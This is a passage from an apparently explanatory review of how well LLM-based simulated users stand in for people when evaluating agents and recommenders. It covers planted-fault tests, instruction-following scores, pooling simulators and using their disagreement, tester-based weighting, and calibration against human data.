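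The evidence on over-acceptance is weaker still, because the paper doesn't report how often the tuned simulator accepts a recommendation. It instead scores rejections on how clear they are and how well they fit the user. But the prompt for that test states that the simulator dislikes the film, so the score measures how well a simulator explains a refusal, not whether it would refuse unprompted. The scores, which a language model assigns, also had a correlation of only 0.48 with human ratings over ten responses, which could easily be chance.

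Simulators don't always over-accept recommendations. The evaluation protocol *Concept* (2024) instructed its simulator to keep asking whether a film matched its preferences. Two human evaluators found that the simulator accepted a film whose description clearly didn't match in only 7.44% of cases. The evaluators judged the match from the recommender's own explanation, so a recommender that described its films misleadingly might still get them accepted.

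### A helpful shop assistant and an unhelpful one

A simulator that is too easily satisfied does the most harm when a developer compares two systems, because it hides the faults of the worse one. *ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for this problem. In it, 897 paid participants shopped for clothes and shoes with a conversational recommender, producing 4,146 conversations and 14,736 turns. About 80% of the tasks went to a helpful recommender. The rest went to a deliberately bad one that misread keywords, digressed into trivia and searched the catalogue with incomplete information about the items.

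After each task, participants went back through the conversation and recorded how they had felt at each turn. Average satisfaction was lower with the bad recommender than with the good one (0.23 versus 0.38), and frustration was higher (0.16 versus 0.06). Acceptance of recommendations was 10.8% lower with the bad recommender, but this difference could be due to chance. Participants therefore showed their annoyance more clearly in their ratings than in which recommendations they accepted.

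Meshi and colleagues build a simulator using only conversations with the good recommender and then run it with the bad one, a test they call counterfactual validation. A realistic simulator should express less satisfaction and more criticism, as people did, even though it has no examples of people using a bad recommender.

The researchers compared three simulators, all based on Google's Gemini models. The first had only written instructions, including one to leave if it became too annoyed. The second received the three most similar human conversations as examples at every turn. The third was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash fine-tuned on the human conversations. Each simulator had 300 conversations with each recommender.

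Meshi and Goldman (2026), in a Google post also titled *ConvApparel*, report that the instructed simulator mostly failed to adapt to the bad recommender and stayed polite and patient. The other two simulators rejected more suggestions and showed noticeably more frustration. Yet a classifier trained to tell simulated conversations from human ones identified nearly all the conversations from all three as simulated. A developer who looked only at the classifier's results would have missed the difference in how the simulators reacted, which matters for comparing recommenders.

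Simulated users have no feelings to report, so a language model had to judge how frustrated they were. When Meshi and colleagues had a language model rate the human conversations, its ratings showed the same difference between the recommenders as people's own reports, but exaggerated it. It is therefore fairer to compare the judge's ratings of simulated conversations with its ratings of human conversations, not with people's own reports. The bad recommender was also extremely bad, so a simulator that reacts to it may still miss the difference between two competent systems, which is what developers usually need to measure.

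If every simulator in a pool is as patient as the instructed one, their average will still understate the gap between a good system and a bad one.

### Ten planted faults

Developers who screen simulators with an automatic score also need to know which faults the score can detect. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* by planting faults. They started from real sessions in which people worked with an agent on things like web apps, games and documents. A language model wrote a profile of each person, with their goal, requirements, style and reasons for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that person in a session with a new agent, starting from the original opening message and files.

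For each fault, the researchers reran the same session with one part of the simulator's set-up changed. They scored the normal and faulty versions with four suites of measures, adapted from VISTA, SimulatorArena, SWE-Together and the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index. VISTA checks whether a simulator stays consistent with its description. They counted a fault as detected if the faulty version scored reliably lower on at least one measure in a suite.

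| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together | User-Sim Index, behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one particular agent | no | no | no | no |
| Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Approves broken work | yes | no | no | no |
| Stops too early | no | no | yes | no |
| States every requirement at the start | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Pursues a different goal | no | yes | no | no |
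| Forgets firm requirements | no | no | yes | no |
| Writes in a different style | yes | no | yes | no |
| Helps the agent find and fix errors | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Switches to another language | yes | yes | no | no |
| Faults detected | 6 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Together, the first three suites detect nine of the ten faults, so a developer who uses all three misses far fewer faults than one who relies on a single suite. They miss only favouritism, which can directly change which agent wins. The zero for the User-Sim Index is partly due to noise. The change of style lowered its score in 91% of repeated samples of 100 sessions, but the size of the drop varied too much to meet the criterion.

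Some scores moved in the wrong direction. When the simulated users approved broken work, VISTA's measures rose in about 99% of the samples, perhaps because a user who never objects rarely contradicts its profile. A developer who kept the simulators with the highest VISTA scores could therefore be keeping those worst at noticing bad work.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own suite, which detects all ten faults. It has three parts:

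- Ranking agreement measures whether the simulated users' reactions put the agents in the same order as real users' reactions do.
- Population-level faithfulness compares simulated and real users as groups, for example in how often they report errors, how long they talk and how much information they supply.
- Individual-level faithfulness checks whether each simulated user keeps the goal, requirements and manner of the person it represents.

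The perfect score is less impressive because the same researchers chose both the faults and the measures. The margin was also narrow for favouritism, the fault that only their suite detected. Favouritism lowered ranking agreement by 0.04 for their suite, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.08, and by 0.03 for SimulatorArena, with an interval that just reached zero.

The new suite's population-level measures can also miss faults. Stopping early improved the simulator's population-level score, because the normal simulated users talked for longer than real people and the fault shortened their sessions to a more realistic length. Only the individual-level part of the suite detected this fault. When simulated users approved broken work in half the conversations in a set, the population-level measures identified the set as faulty no better than chance. They succeeded only when every conversation had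 the fault, but a real simulator is more likely to make this mistake only some of the time.

The suite is also a poor filter for single conversations. At a threshold strict enough to reject 95% of faulty conversations, its best measure for individual conversations would keep only 10% of normal ones. It is more useful for comparing whole simulators.

### Six simulators compared

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues applied the suite to six simulators, using 351 real sessions. They also used nine agents to measure ranking agreement. Three simulators used their own profiles with different models, two used the prompts from SimulatorArena and τ²-bench, and the sixth was MIMESIS-9B, a trained simulator. Scores run from 0 to 100.

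| Simulator | Ranking agreement | Population level | Individual level | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena prompt, GPT-5 mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench prompt, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

A different simulator leads in each of the three parts. MIMESIS-9B ties for second at the population level but is last on ranking agreement, so simulated users can resemble real ones in their overall habits and still poorly predict which agent people prefer.

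The SimulatorArena prompt's lead over Sonnet 5 in ranking agreement is uncertain. Nine agents form 36 pairs, and the SimulatorArena prompt put about 6 pairs in the wrong order, compared with about 10 for Sonnet 5. That difference could easily disappear with another nine agents. The same language model also labelled both the real users' reactions, which determined the reference order, and the simulated reactions, so any bias in its labelling affects both.

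One session shows why ranking agreement can be low. A simulated user asked two agents for a YouTube channel package that included a logo and banner. One agent delivered both as image files. The other wrote prompts for generating the images elsewhere and delivered no files. The simulated user called both results "perfect".

The individual-level scores can be too strict, however. In another session, the person asked for a channel idea and chose alternate history from the agent's suggestions. The simulated user got different suggestions from a new agent and chose digital mysteries. The new suite scored this as a major change of goal, while VISTA and SWE-Together gave full marks. Full marks seem at least as reasonable, because the opening request named no topic and someone who receives different suggestions may well choose differently.

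### Following the instructions

τ-bench and its successors give the simulator explicit instructions, which allows a narrower test of whether the simulator follows them. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) turned the instructions for 375 tasks into 2,141 criteria, such as not giving an order number before the agent asks. A language model then checked each conversation against the criteria that applied, and the score is the share of conversations in which the simulator met all of them.

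This is a strict standard. With between five and six criteria per task, a simulator that met each one 95% of the time, independently, would score only about 75%.

In another swap experiment, Jain and Sandhu kept GPT-5.5 as the agent and changed only the simulated customer. The costs in the table are for the simulator alone.

| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | All instructions followed | Cost per conversation |
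|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6% | 86.4% | $0.056 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4% | 77.8% | $0.184 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9% | 61.2% | $0.025 |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7% | 84.5% | $0.018 |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0% | 75.9% | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 72.0% | 75.2% | $0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.4% | 59.9% | $0.014 |

The success rate varies by 15.2 percentage points across simulators, more than the 8.9 points Seshadri and colleagues found. Removing one simulator, GPT-5.4 mini, halves the range to 7.6 points. The most expensive simulator is not the most faithful. Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemma 31B and GPT-4.1 mini together cost less than half as much as Sonnet 4.6, although using all three would triple the cost of running the agent.

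Simulators that produce similar success rates can behave very differently. The agent did about equally well with Gemini and Qwen as the customer, but Gemini followed all its instructions far more often than Qwen did. Across all the simulators, the simulated customer broke at least one instruction in 24.4% of successful conversations.

The most common fault was giving information too early, which happened 480 times. It lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, and its effect was positive about as often as negative. Pursuing the wrong goal was rarer, with 134 cases, but lowered success by about 52 points. These figures compare conversations that happened to contain a fault with conversations that did not, so task difficulty may explain part of the differences.

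Early disclosure matters more if the developer wants to know how the agent works. In successful conversations, an agent whose customer gave information early made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. A test with such customers might measure the agent's success rate accurately but give a poor estimate of how well it gathers information.

Even this narrow kind of faithfulness has separate parts. The simulators' scores for not disclosing information early were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the other criteria. Without the disclosure criteria, Qwen rose from sixth place to third and Gemma 26B fell from fourth to last.

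The language model that checked the conversations also made mistakes. In telecom tasks, a program can verify whether the simulated customer changed the phone settings. The program found 54 conversations missing a required action, and the language model had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

Jain and Sandhu's score is useful for finding simulators that lose track of the task. They say it doesn't measure realism, and a simulator with a perfect score would probably be more competent than real customers.

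### Sounding human and failing like people

*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) tested whether simulators that talk more like people also produce more humanlike results. It took 483 conversations from the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, in which people played customers talking to GPT-5.2, and compared several ways of giving a simulator a persona, using the same tasks.

Calibrated User Embeddings (CUE) converts a real conversation into a list of numbers that represents the user's behaviour and style. A small language model turns the numbers into written instructions, which go into the simulator's prompt with examples of how similar users write. CUE can imitate a particular person or generate a new user. Another method, PPol, automatically searches for persona descriptions that make simulated users resemble real ones.

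To measure detectability in the table, a judge tried to pick the human conversation from pairs of one human and one simulated conversation. A detectability of 0 means the judge did no better than chance, and 0.5 means it was always right. The agent's success rate with real people was 61%.

| Model playing the customer | Persona method | Detectability | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.44 | 40% |
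| Llama 3.1 8B | PPol | 0.18 | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | CUE | 0.22 | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | None | 0.44 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | PPol | 0.09 | 39% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | CUE | 0.18 | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | None | 0.38 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | PPol | 0.17 | 27% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | CUE | 0.14 | 73% |

PPol made all three models harder to tell from people but moved all three success rates further from the human one. With Gemini as the customer, Kantharuban and Mueller attributed 88% of failures under PPol to the simulated user, compared with 21% when the customers were real people. The persona apparently made the simulator sound more human but interfered with its task. CUE brought the success rate much closer to the human one with Gemini, made no difference with GPT-5.4 Mini, and moved it further away with Llama.

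Pooling the same figures by averaging over the three models gives a success rate of 50% with no persona, 27% with PPol and 56% with CUE. The PPol average is off by 34 points because all three models give results far too low. The CUE average is closer to 61% than any of the three individual results, but only because Llama's low result offsets two high ones. Without Llama, the average would be about 72%.

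These simulators often underestimated the agent, while most of the general-purpose models in the original study overestimated it. The direction of the error thus depends on the models and prompts in the pool, so a developer can't correct it by always subtracting a few points.

Even a simulator with a correct average may succeed and fail on different tasks than people do. Kantharuban and Mueller measured task-by-task agreement with a macro-F1 score, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0.5 for coin tosses. CUE with Gemini scored highest, at 0.62, and Gemini without a persona scored 0.56. Two people given the same task may get different outcomes, so even a perfect simulator would score below 1, but Kantharuban and Mueller don't report how far below.

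### Choosing simulators for a pool

Different simulators do best on these tests because the tests measure different things, so the choice of simulator should start from what the developer wants to estimate. A developer who wants to estimate an agent's success rate should check whether the simulator reproduces success rates measured with people on similar tasks. The PPol results show that a realistic style is not a substitute for this check.

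Each simulator used to choose between two agents needs to respond to differences in their quality. A developer can check this by running the simulator with the current agent and a deliberately weakened version, much as Meshi and colleagues did with their two recommenders. If the success rate or the simulated user's satisfaction hardly changes, the simulator will probably also miss smaller differences. A little human data on the same two versions would show how large the change should be.

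Early disclosure barely affects the success rate, but it is a serious fault if the developer wants to know how an agent asks questions or recovers missing information. A simulator that is good enough for estimating success may therefore be unsuitable for studying these behaviors.

Using the same score to select every simulator in a pool can also create a shared error. If half of the candidates tend to approve broken work and the developer keeps the candidates with the highest VISTA scores, most of the resulting pool may have that fault. The selected simulators' results would then agree more closely than those of the original candidates, and the developer could mistake that agreement for accuracy.

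## Studies that pool simulators and measure their disagreement

A developer who runs several simulators can see how much they disagree before recruiting any people. If larger disagreement tended to accompany larger error, the developer could use it to identify which results most need a human check. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi tested for this relationship on opinion surveys, with language models answering the questions in place of people.

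### Sixty questions in twelve countries

The human answers come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Zerhoudi used 60 questions and 12 countries, including the United States, Japan, Kenya and Lebanon. Six models from four families acted as respondents: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, two Mistral models, a Gemma model and a Qwen model. For each country, each model answered every question repeatedly, each time as a randomly sampled person from that country. Zerhoudi calculated the share of simulated people who chose each option, then averaged the shares across the six models.

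In this study, a level is the share of a country's people who choose a particular option, and a contrast is the difference between two countries' shares. The study has 2,616 levels and 14,388 contrasts.

Zerhoudi tests whether an estimate is within 10 percentage points of the human value. Because the survey and the simulation are both samples, the measured error is uncertain, so Zerhoudi puts a 95% interval around it. The estimate is valid if the whole interval lies inside the 10-point margin, invalid if the whole interval lies outside it, and unresolved otherwise. With the study's typical standard errors (1.6 points for the survey and 2.5 for the simulation), the interval for a level extends about 6 points either side. An estimate that is 3 points off is then valid, one 18 points off is invalid, and one 12 points off is unresolved.

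A contrast between two countries includes the sampling error of both, so its interval is wider, at about 8 points either side. To count as valid, a typical contrast must be within 2 points of the human difference. The interval is much wider than that margin, which helps explain why 48% of the contrasts were unresolved. Another 20% were valid and 32% were invalid.

The disagreement score is the average distance between each simulator's result and the mean result. If six simulators give 20%, 25%, 30%, 30%, 35% and 40%, the mean is 30% and the disagreement score is 5 percentage points.

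Zerhoudi uses the AUC to measure how well disagreement identifies invalid estimates. The AUC is the probability that the simulators disagree more about a randomly chosen invalid estimate than about a randomly chosen valid one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Zerhoudi excludes unresolved estimates from this calculation.

### Better at flagging contrasts than levels

The AUC was 0.87 for contrasts and 0.71 for levels. Zerhoudi attributes the difference to errors the models share, which their disagreement can't reveal. Some of this shared error cancels in a contrast, so a larger proportion of the remaining error comes from things the models disagree about.

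In these data, 58% of the error variance was common to all six models, and 65% of that common part was the same in every country. Averaging the models removes the 42% that was not shared, so the average has a typical error about a quarter smaller than that of a model picked at random from the six (√0.58 ≈ 0.76). A contrast between two countries cancels the constant part of the shared error but includes the varying part from both countries, so the average error was 16.6 points for contrasts, only about a sixth less than the 19.9 points for levels.

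The figure of 0.87 probably overstates how useful the warning would be in practice. The questions average between three and four options, and each option counts as a separate estimate. When hardly anyone chooses an option, the models tend to agree on a share near zero and to be nearly right, which makes valid estimates easy to recognise. When Zerhoudi kept only the option that the models chose most often for each question, the AUC fell to 0.61 for contrasts and 0.35 for levels. A value below 0.5 means that the models tended to agree more about the levels they got wrong.

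Another of Zerhoudi's checks suggests the same explanation. The random variation within each model's answers, combined over the six models, predicted invalid contrasts as well as disagreement did, with an AUC of 0.88. This variation is greatest when an option's share is near 50% and smallest when it is near 0% or 100%, so it partly measures whether the option is rare. But the advantage of contrasts over levels is better established than the size of either figure, because it appears in every version of the analysis.

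For five of the six models, disagreement among the models predicted a model's invalid contrasts better than random variation across repeated runs of that model did. On the same estimates, disagreement had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80, while random variation had an AUC of only 0.51 to 0.58.

Using one model per family gave an AUC of 0.88, compared with 0.87 for all six models, so the second GPT and second Mistral models did not improve the warning. Zerhoudi examined the effect of pool size in a separate analysis that converted ordered answers (such as "very worried" to "not worried at all") into average scores. For differences between countries' scores, the AUC rose from 0.66 with two models to 0.73 with six. For the scores themselves, the AUC was 0.51 even with all six models, which is barely better than guessing.

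Low disagreement is also weak evidence that an estimate is right. In the same analysis, 45.6% of the contrasts with low disagreement were invalid, compared with 67.3% of those with high disagreement.

### Correcting estimates with human answers

Human data can reveal error that the models share and that their disagreement doesn't show. Zerhoudi used seven countries for calibration and five for testing. If the models overstate the share who answer "very worried" by an average of 12 points in the seven calibration countries, for example, the correction subtracts 12 points from the estimate for each of the other five. Across all questions and options, the correction cut the average error in the test countries from 19.4 points to 12.9.

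As a control, Zerhoudi applied corrections from other questions, which raised the error to 24.6 points. The real correction worked best where the shared error was most uniform across countries, removing 12.3 points for the most uniform third of questions but only 1.9 for the least uniform third. The correction left disagreement unchanged because it moved all six models' estimates by the same amount.

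Some of the improvement may owe little to the simulators. With a little algebra, the corrected estimate for a new country equals

human average in the seven countries + (simulated share in the new country − simulated average in the seven)

The simulators contribute only the part in brackets. Someone with the human answers from seven countries could skip the simulation and use the average of those answers as the prediction for an eighth. Zerhoudi doesn't compare the correction with this simpler method, so it is unclear how much the six models added.

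The equivalent for a customer-service agent would be to have people test several versions, measure how far the simulator pool overstates each version's success rate, and subtract the average overstatement from the pool's result for the next version. This would work only if the pool overstated the next version's success rate by about the same amount.

### Sending doubtful cases to people

Disagreement between simulators can also help decide which contrasts to test with people when the budget for human studies is limited. Zerhoudi simulated sending the 20% of contrasts with the most disagreement to people and keeping the simulated estimates for the rest. Among the remaining contrasts with a clear verdict, the share that was invalid (wrong by more than 10 points) fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

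No signal could have done very well here, because there were more invalid contrasts than the budget could cover. Even if every contrast sent to people had been invalid, about 39% of the resolved contrasts would still have been invalid, by a rough count from the published totals. Sending half of all contrasts to people reduced the invalid share of those kept from 32% to 20%. The kept contrasts include unresolved ones, which still made up nearly half.

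Zerhoudi also works out when a human check is worth its cost. If a check costs c_human and a wrong estimate costs c_wrong, the developer should send a case to people when

probability that the estimate is invalid > c_human / c_wrong

For example, if a check costs $300 and a wrong decision costs $1,000, the developer should check every estimate with more than a 30% chance of being invalid. At that ratio, the rule kept 35% of the simulated contrasts and cost 13% less than the cheaper of checking everything and checking nothing. The largest saving at any cost ratio was 17%. These savings assume that the human check is always right and that there is enough human data to convert disagreement into a probability.

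### Evidence from live conversations

All of these results concern one-shot answers, where a survey respondent picks an option. A simulated customer influences what the agent does next, and an early mistake can change the rest of the conversation. Surveys also have no system under test, so these studies compare populations rather than agents.

Zerhoudi tried one small extension of the analysis to conversation, using recorded dialogues in which one person tries to persuade another to donate money. It compared the simulators' behaviour with people's actual donation decisions. Every simulator overstated engagement, and the errors were smaller for contrasts than for levels, as in the surveys. But the overstatement was so uniform that it left too few different outcomes to test whether disagreement predicted error. The paper gives no figures for this analysis.

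No published study appears to have averaged results from a pool of simulators in live conversations and compared the average with human results on the same tasks. The averages calculated earlier from Kantharuban and Mueller's figures come closest, but they cover only one agent and three models that were not chosen as a pool. A better test would choose the pool in advance, include several agents that people have also tried, and check both the success rates and the differences between agents.

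Some of the necessary data already exist. Researchers could average the ratings from the five simulators that Dou and colleagues ran and compare the result with that study's human ratings, without collecting new conversations with people.

### Weighting simulators by what they get right

A plain average gives a poor simulator as much influence as a good one. Labhishetty and Zhai (2021), in *An Exploration of Tester-based Evaluation of User Simulators*, proposed a way to tell good simulators from poor ones without human data. They use testers, which are pairs of systems where one is already known, or at least strongly expected, to be better than the other. A simulator passes a tester if the better system also does better with that simulator.

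The expected order may be wrong for some tasks or users, which would make the tester misleading. Labhishetty and Zhai (2022), in *RATE*, therefore estimate the reliability of the testers and the simulators together. A simulator earns weight by passing reliable testers, and a tester earns weight when reliable simulators pass it. Labhishetty (2023), in *Models and Evaluation of User Simulation in Information Retrieval*, gives the algorithm in full:

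1. Run every simulator with every tester, and record the success rate F(S,T), the share of tasks on which simulator S puts tester T's two systems in the expected order.
2. Set the weight R(T) of every tester to 1.
3. Set each simulator's weight to its average success rate, counting each tester according to its weight: R(S) = Σ F(S,T) R(T) / Σ R(T), summed over testers.
4. Set each tester's weight in the same way: R(T) = Σ F(S,T) R(S) / Σ R(S), summed over simulators.
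5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the weights stop changing.

Labhishetty's experiment used search engines and 47 search topics. One tester compares an ordinary engine with a version that should do better because it also uses the user's earlier queries. Another compares it with a version that should do worse because it no longer gives extra weight to rare words. The table shows the results of applying the algorithm to these two testers and three of Labhishetty's simulated searchers. The success rates are Labhishetty's, and the weights are calculated using the steps above.

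| Simulated searcher | Success, earlier-queries tester | Success, rare-words tester | Weight after round 1 | Weight after round 2 | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types two or three words, clicks only relevant results | 0.766 | 0.532 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Types one word, sometimes clicks irrelevant results | 0.809 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Types and clicks at random | 0.021 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

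In round 1, both testers count equally, so the first searcher's weight is (0.766 + 0.532) / 2 = 0.65. Step 4 gives the earlier-queries tester a weight of 0.78. The rare-words tester gets only 0.32 because two of the three searchers never pass it. In round 2, the one-word searcher's weight rises from 0.40 to 0.57, since the tester it failed now counts for less. After a few more rounds, the testers' weights settle at 0.78 and 0.29.

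With all six testers and four searchers, Labhishetty obtained weights of 0.71, 0.65 and 0.63 for the three sensible searchers and 0.01 for the random one. The method clearly identified the useless simulator, but its ranking of the other three is less convincing. The one-word searcher received a lower weight because it scored exactly zero on a test that it could not have passed, however realistic it was. When a query has only one word, changing that word's weight multiplies every document's score by the same number and leaves the order unchanged. The two engines therefore probably tied on every topic, which counts as a failure.

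A developer could build testers for conversational agents by damaging an agent in known ways, as Bodhwani and colleagues did when they cut off an agent's replies. *Metaphorical User Simulators for Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun et al., 2022) brought the tester method to dialogue. According to Balog and Zhai, its testers compare versions of a recommender that differ in how much of the conversation so far they receive, how good their retrieval is, or how much training data they had.

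The circular weighting has a weakness when the pooled models are similar. If most of the simulators fail a correct tester for the same reason, step 4 lowers the tester's weight, so the failure counts less against them. Suppose a tester compares a polite agent with a rude one, and most of the simulated customers are too patient to react to rudeness. The tester will lose weight, and an impatient customer that passes it will get less credit.

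A majority can distort the weights in a variant of the algorithm where a simulator scores well if its success rate with each tester is close to the tester's current weight. Labhishetty added copies of the random searcher until there were 50. Their weight rose to 0.98, and the three sensible searchers fell to between 0.22 and 0.31, because random behaviour had become typical of the pool. In the version described in the steps above, the simulators' weights hardly changed. But random searchers fail almost every tester, so this experiment doesn't show what would happen with 50 plausible simulators that share a subtler fault.

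A small amount of human data would help with this problem. Labhishetty suggests running some testers with real users and starting the algorithm from those testers' success rates. If a developer kept these testers' weights fixed in later rounds, the simulators' results could no longer override the results from real users.

### Weighting by agreement, and leaving one out

*SIMEVAL-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) presents a toolkit that uses a related method without testers. The toolkit combines the simulators' rankings of several search engines into a consensus, weights each simulator by its correlation with that consensus, and recalculates the consensus with the new weights. It repeats these last two steps until the weights settle, which took at most three rounds.

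The experiments used four simulated searchers. Two are statistical models of clicking, and a third imitates the style of a language model. These three respond to whether a result is relevant, while the fourth follows a naive rule and clicks mostly on the top results, whatever they contain. The ten search engines are artificial, and each ranks documents by a different mixture of true relevance and random noise. The simulators can be checked against a trusted ranking of the engines, which comes from stored relevance labels.

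| Simulated searcher | Weight | Pairs of engines in the right order (of 45) |
|---|---|---|
| Click model with satisfaction | 1.208 | 45 |
| Language-model style | 1.204 | 44 |
| Click model with position effects | 1.199 | 41 |
| Naive top-result clicker | 0.185 | 24 |

These figures are for AOL search logs, and the last column is calculated from the published rank correlations. The naive searcher gets about 4% of the total weight, instead of the 20% it would get if all five panel members were weighted equally. The other three have nearly the same weight, although one of them makes four mistakes and another makes none. In this case, the weighting did little more than dropping one bad simulator and averaging the rest would have done.

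The fifth member of the panel is the trusted ranking, with a weight of 1.204. Including it makes the result look better than it might in practice, since a developer who already had a trusted ranking would have little need for simulators. Without it, weighting by agreement favors simulators whose rankings match the others'. A trained simulator that disagreed with three prompted assistants would lose influence, even if it were the only one that reacted as people do.

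A classifier distinguished the naive searcher's sessions from real ones about as well as it did those of the third searcher in the table (AUCs of 0.92 and 0.91), so a test of how human the sessions looked would not have singled out the naive searcher. Yet one of the two ranked the engines almost correctly and the other did no better than chance. Over 48 runs, Zerhoudi found almost no correlation (0.09) between the classifier's score and a simulator's accuracy in ranking engines. Accuracy correlated more strongly (0.43, in the expected direction) with how closely a simulator matched the depth at which people click. The 48 runs come from only four simulators on two datasets, with six random seeds each, so they provide much less evidence than 48 independent runs would.

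Zerhoudi also removed each simulator in turn and recalculated the ranking. The same engine came first every time on all four datasets, while engines in the middle of the ranking moved noticeably. The engines were designed to differ widely, so a stable winner is not surprising. Real agents competing for release are likely to be closer together, like the engines in the middle.

For a plain average, leaving one simulator out is another way of measuring disagreement. If K simulators have the mean m and one of them has the result x, removing it changes the mean by

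(m − x) / (K − 1)

Removing a simulator that is 6 points above the average of a pool of four therefore lowers the average by 2 points. This close relationship is visible in the survey study, where instability under leave-one-out predicted invalid contrasts with an AUC of 0.86, almost the same as disagreement did. The leave-one-out check adds more when the result is a decision. If agent A beats agent B with the full pool but loses when one particular simulator is removed, the developer knows to read that simulator's conversations.

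### Estimating human results from both sources

The methods above use human data to check or adjust a pool. Another approach is to combine human and simulated results into an estimate. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this statistical calibration. They contrast it with the more common practice of showing that a simulator resembles people in one setting and then using it unadjusted in another. They argue that the common practice is fine for exploring ideas but can't support firm conclusions, because even small errors distort the results if they are related to the thing being compared.

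In one example from Hullman and colleagues, a language model's labels were right 90% of the time. When researchers used the labels in a regression as if they were human ones, the estimate was off by roughly 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Hullman and colleagues also cite a replication of 156 experiments in psychology and management. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found with people, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people. A developer who compared two equally good agents with such simulators could easily find a difference that doesn't exist.

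A method called prediction-powered inference starts from the human result and uses the simulators to make it more precise. Suppose people attempt n tasks, and the simulator pool attempts the same n tasks and a much larger set of N similar ones. The estimated human success rate is

H_n − λ(S_n − S_N)

H_n is the success rate with people, S_n is the pool's rate on the same tasks, and S_N is the pool's rate on the larger set. The number λ controls how much weight the simulators get.

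In an invented example, an agent succeeds with people on 62% of 100 tasks. With the pool, it succeeds on 74% of those tasks and on 70% of 2,000 others. The pool's results suggest that the 100 tasks were about 4 points easier than usual. With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 − (74 − 70) = 58%, and with λ = 0.5 it is 60%. The pool overstates the success rate by 12 points on the shared tasks, but this cancels out of the estimate because it affects both S_n and S_N.

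The estimate therefore works even if the pool is biased, as long as the pool's results help predict which tasks succeed with people. If ρ is the correlation between human and simulated results across tasks, and N is very large, the best λ gives an estimate whose variance is 1 − ρ² times that of the human-only estimate. With ρ = 0.3, 100 human tasks give the same precision as about 110 would without simulators, and with ρ = 0.6, the same as about 156. Hullman and colleagues report that the gains in practice have so far been modest. They may be small for simulated customers too, since in Kantharuban and Mueller's experiment even the best simulator's results matched people's only moderately on which tasks failed.

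Averaging several simulators can raise ρ by removing some of each one's peculiarities on individual tasks, while the human data correct the average error they share. The method still requires that the tasks people attempt represent the larger set and that the simulators have not been trained on those tasks.

Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), researchers at Spotify, consider the harder case in which nobody has tested the new system with people. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* proposes learning from earlier experiments how simulated outcomes relate to human ones, then using that relationship to convert new simulated results into estimates of human outcomes. In a public archive of headline tests from the news site Upworthy, the language model's raw output recovered only 39% of the headlines' effect on people, and this calibration closed the gap.

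Translating simulated results into human ones depends on two assumptions, surrogacy and comparability. Surrogacy means that the simulated outcome reflects everything about the choice of system that affects human outcomes. Suppose two agents both succeed with 70% of simulated customers, but one succeeds with 65% of real customers and the other with 55%. Any formula that converts simulated rates into human ones would give both agents the same rate, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. Comparability means that the relationship learned from old experiments still holds in the new one.

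A developer with human results for earlier agents can test the first assumption. After calibration, the predictions for each agent should be right on average. If they are too low for one agent and too high for another, the simulated outcome leaves something out. Even if the assumption holds for the earlier agents, it may not hold for a new one.

Persson and colleagues also recommend averaging several simulated outcomes for each person, all drawn from the same model. In a deliberately noisy computer experiment with a true effect of 0.30, calibration with a single draw gave an estimate of about 0.02, and averaging 200 draws raised it to 0.28. They expect five to ten draws to help considerably in ordinary cases. This result doesn't show whether combining different models would help.

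A pool's average could replace the single model's output in their method, but the theory requires the model, prompt and sampling settings to stay the same between calibration and use. If a provider withdraws one of the pool's models, the developer has to calibrate the new pool with human data again.

Persson and colleagues point out that the assumptions are hardest to defend where simulation would save the most, such as for a new kind of system with no human results behind it. Balog and Zhai recommend using simulation to reduce a large number of candidate systems to a few and then testing those with people, so that the final decision doesn't rely on those assumptions. The developer can also use the results of each human test to recalibrate the pool before the next round.

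## Training studies with one and several simulators

Developers use simulated users to train systems as well as to test them. In reinforcement learning, the system holds thousands of conversations with a simulator, a program scores each one, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The system may learn to suit that particular simulator, and testing it with a different one can reveal whether it has.

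### Early work with several simulators

*How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (2019), by Shi and colleagues, compared six simulators. The simulators differed in how they chose the user's next action and how they worded it. Shi and colleagues trained a system with each simulator and also tested the systems with simulators the systems had not been trained with.

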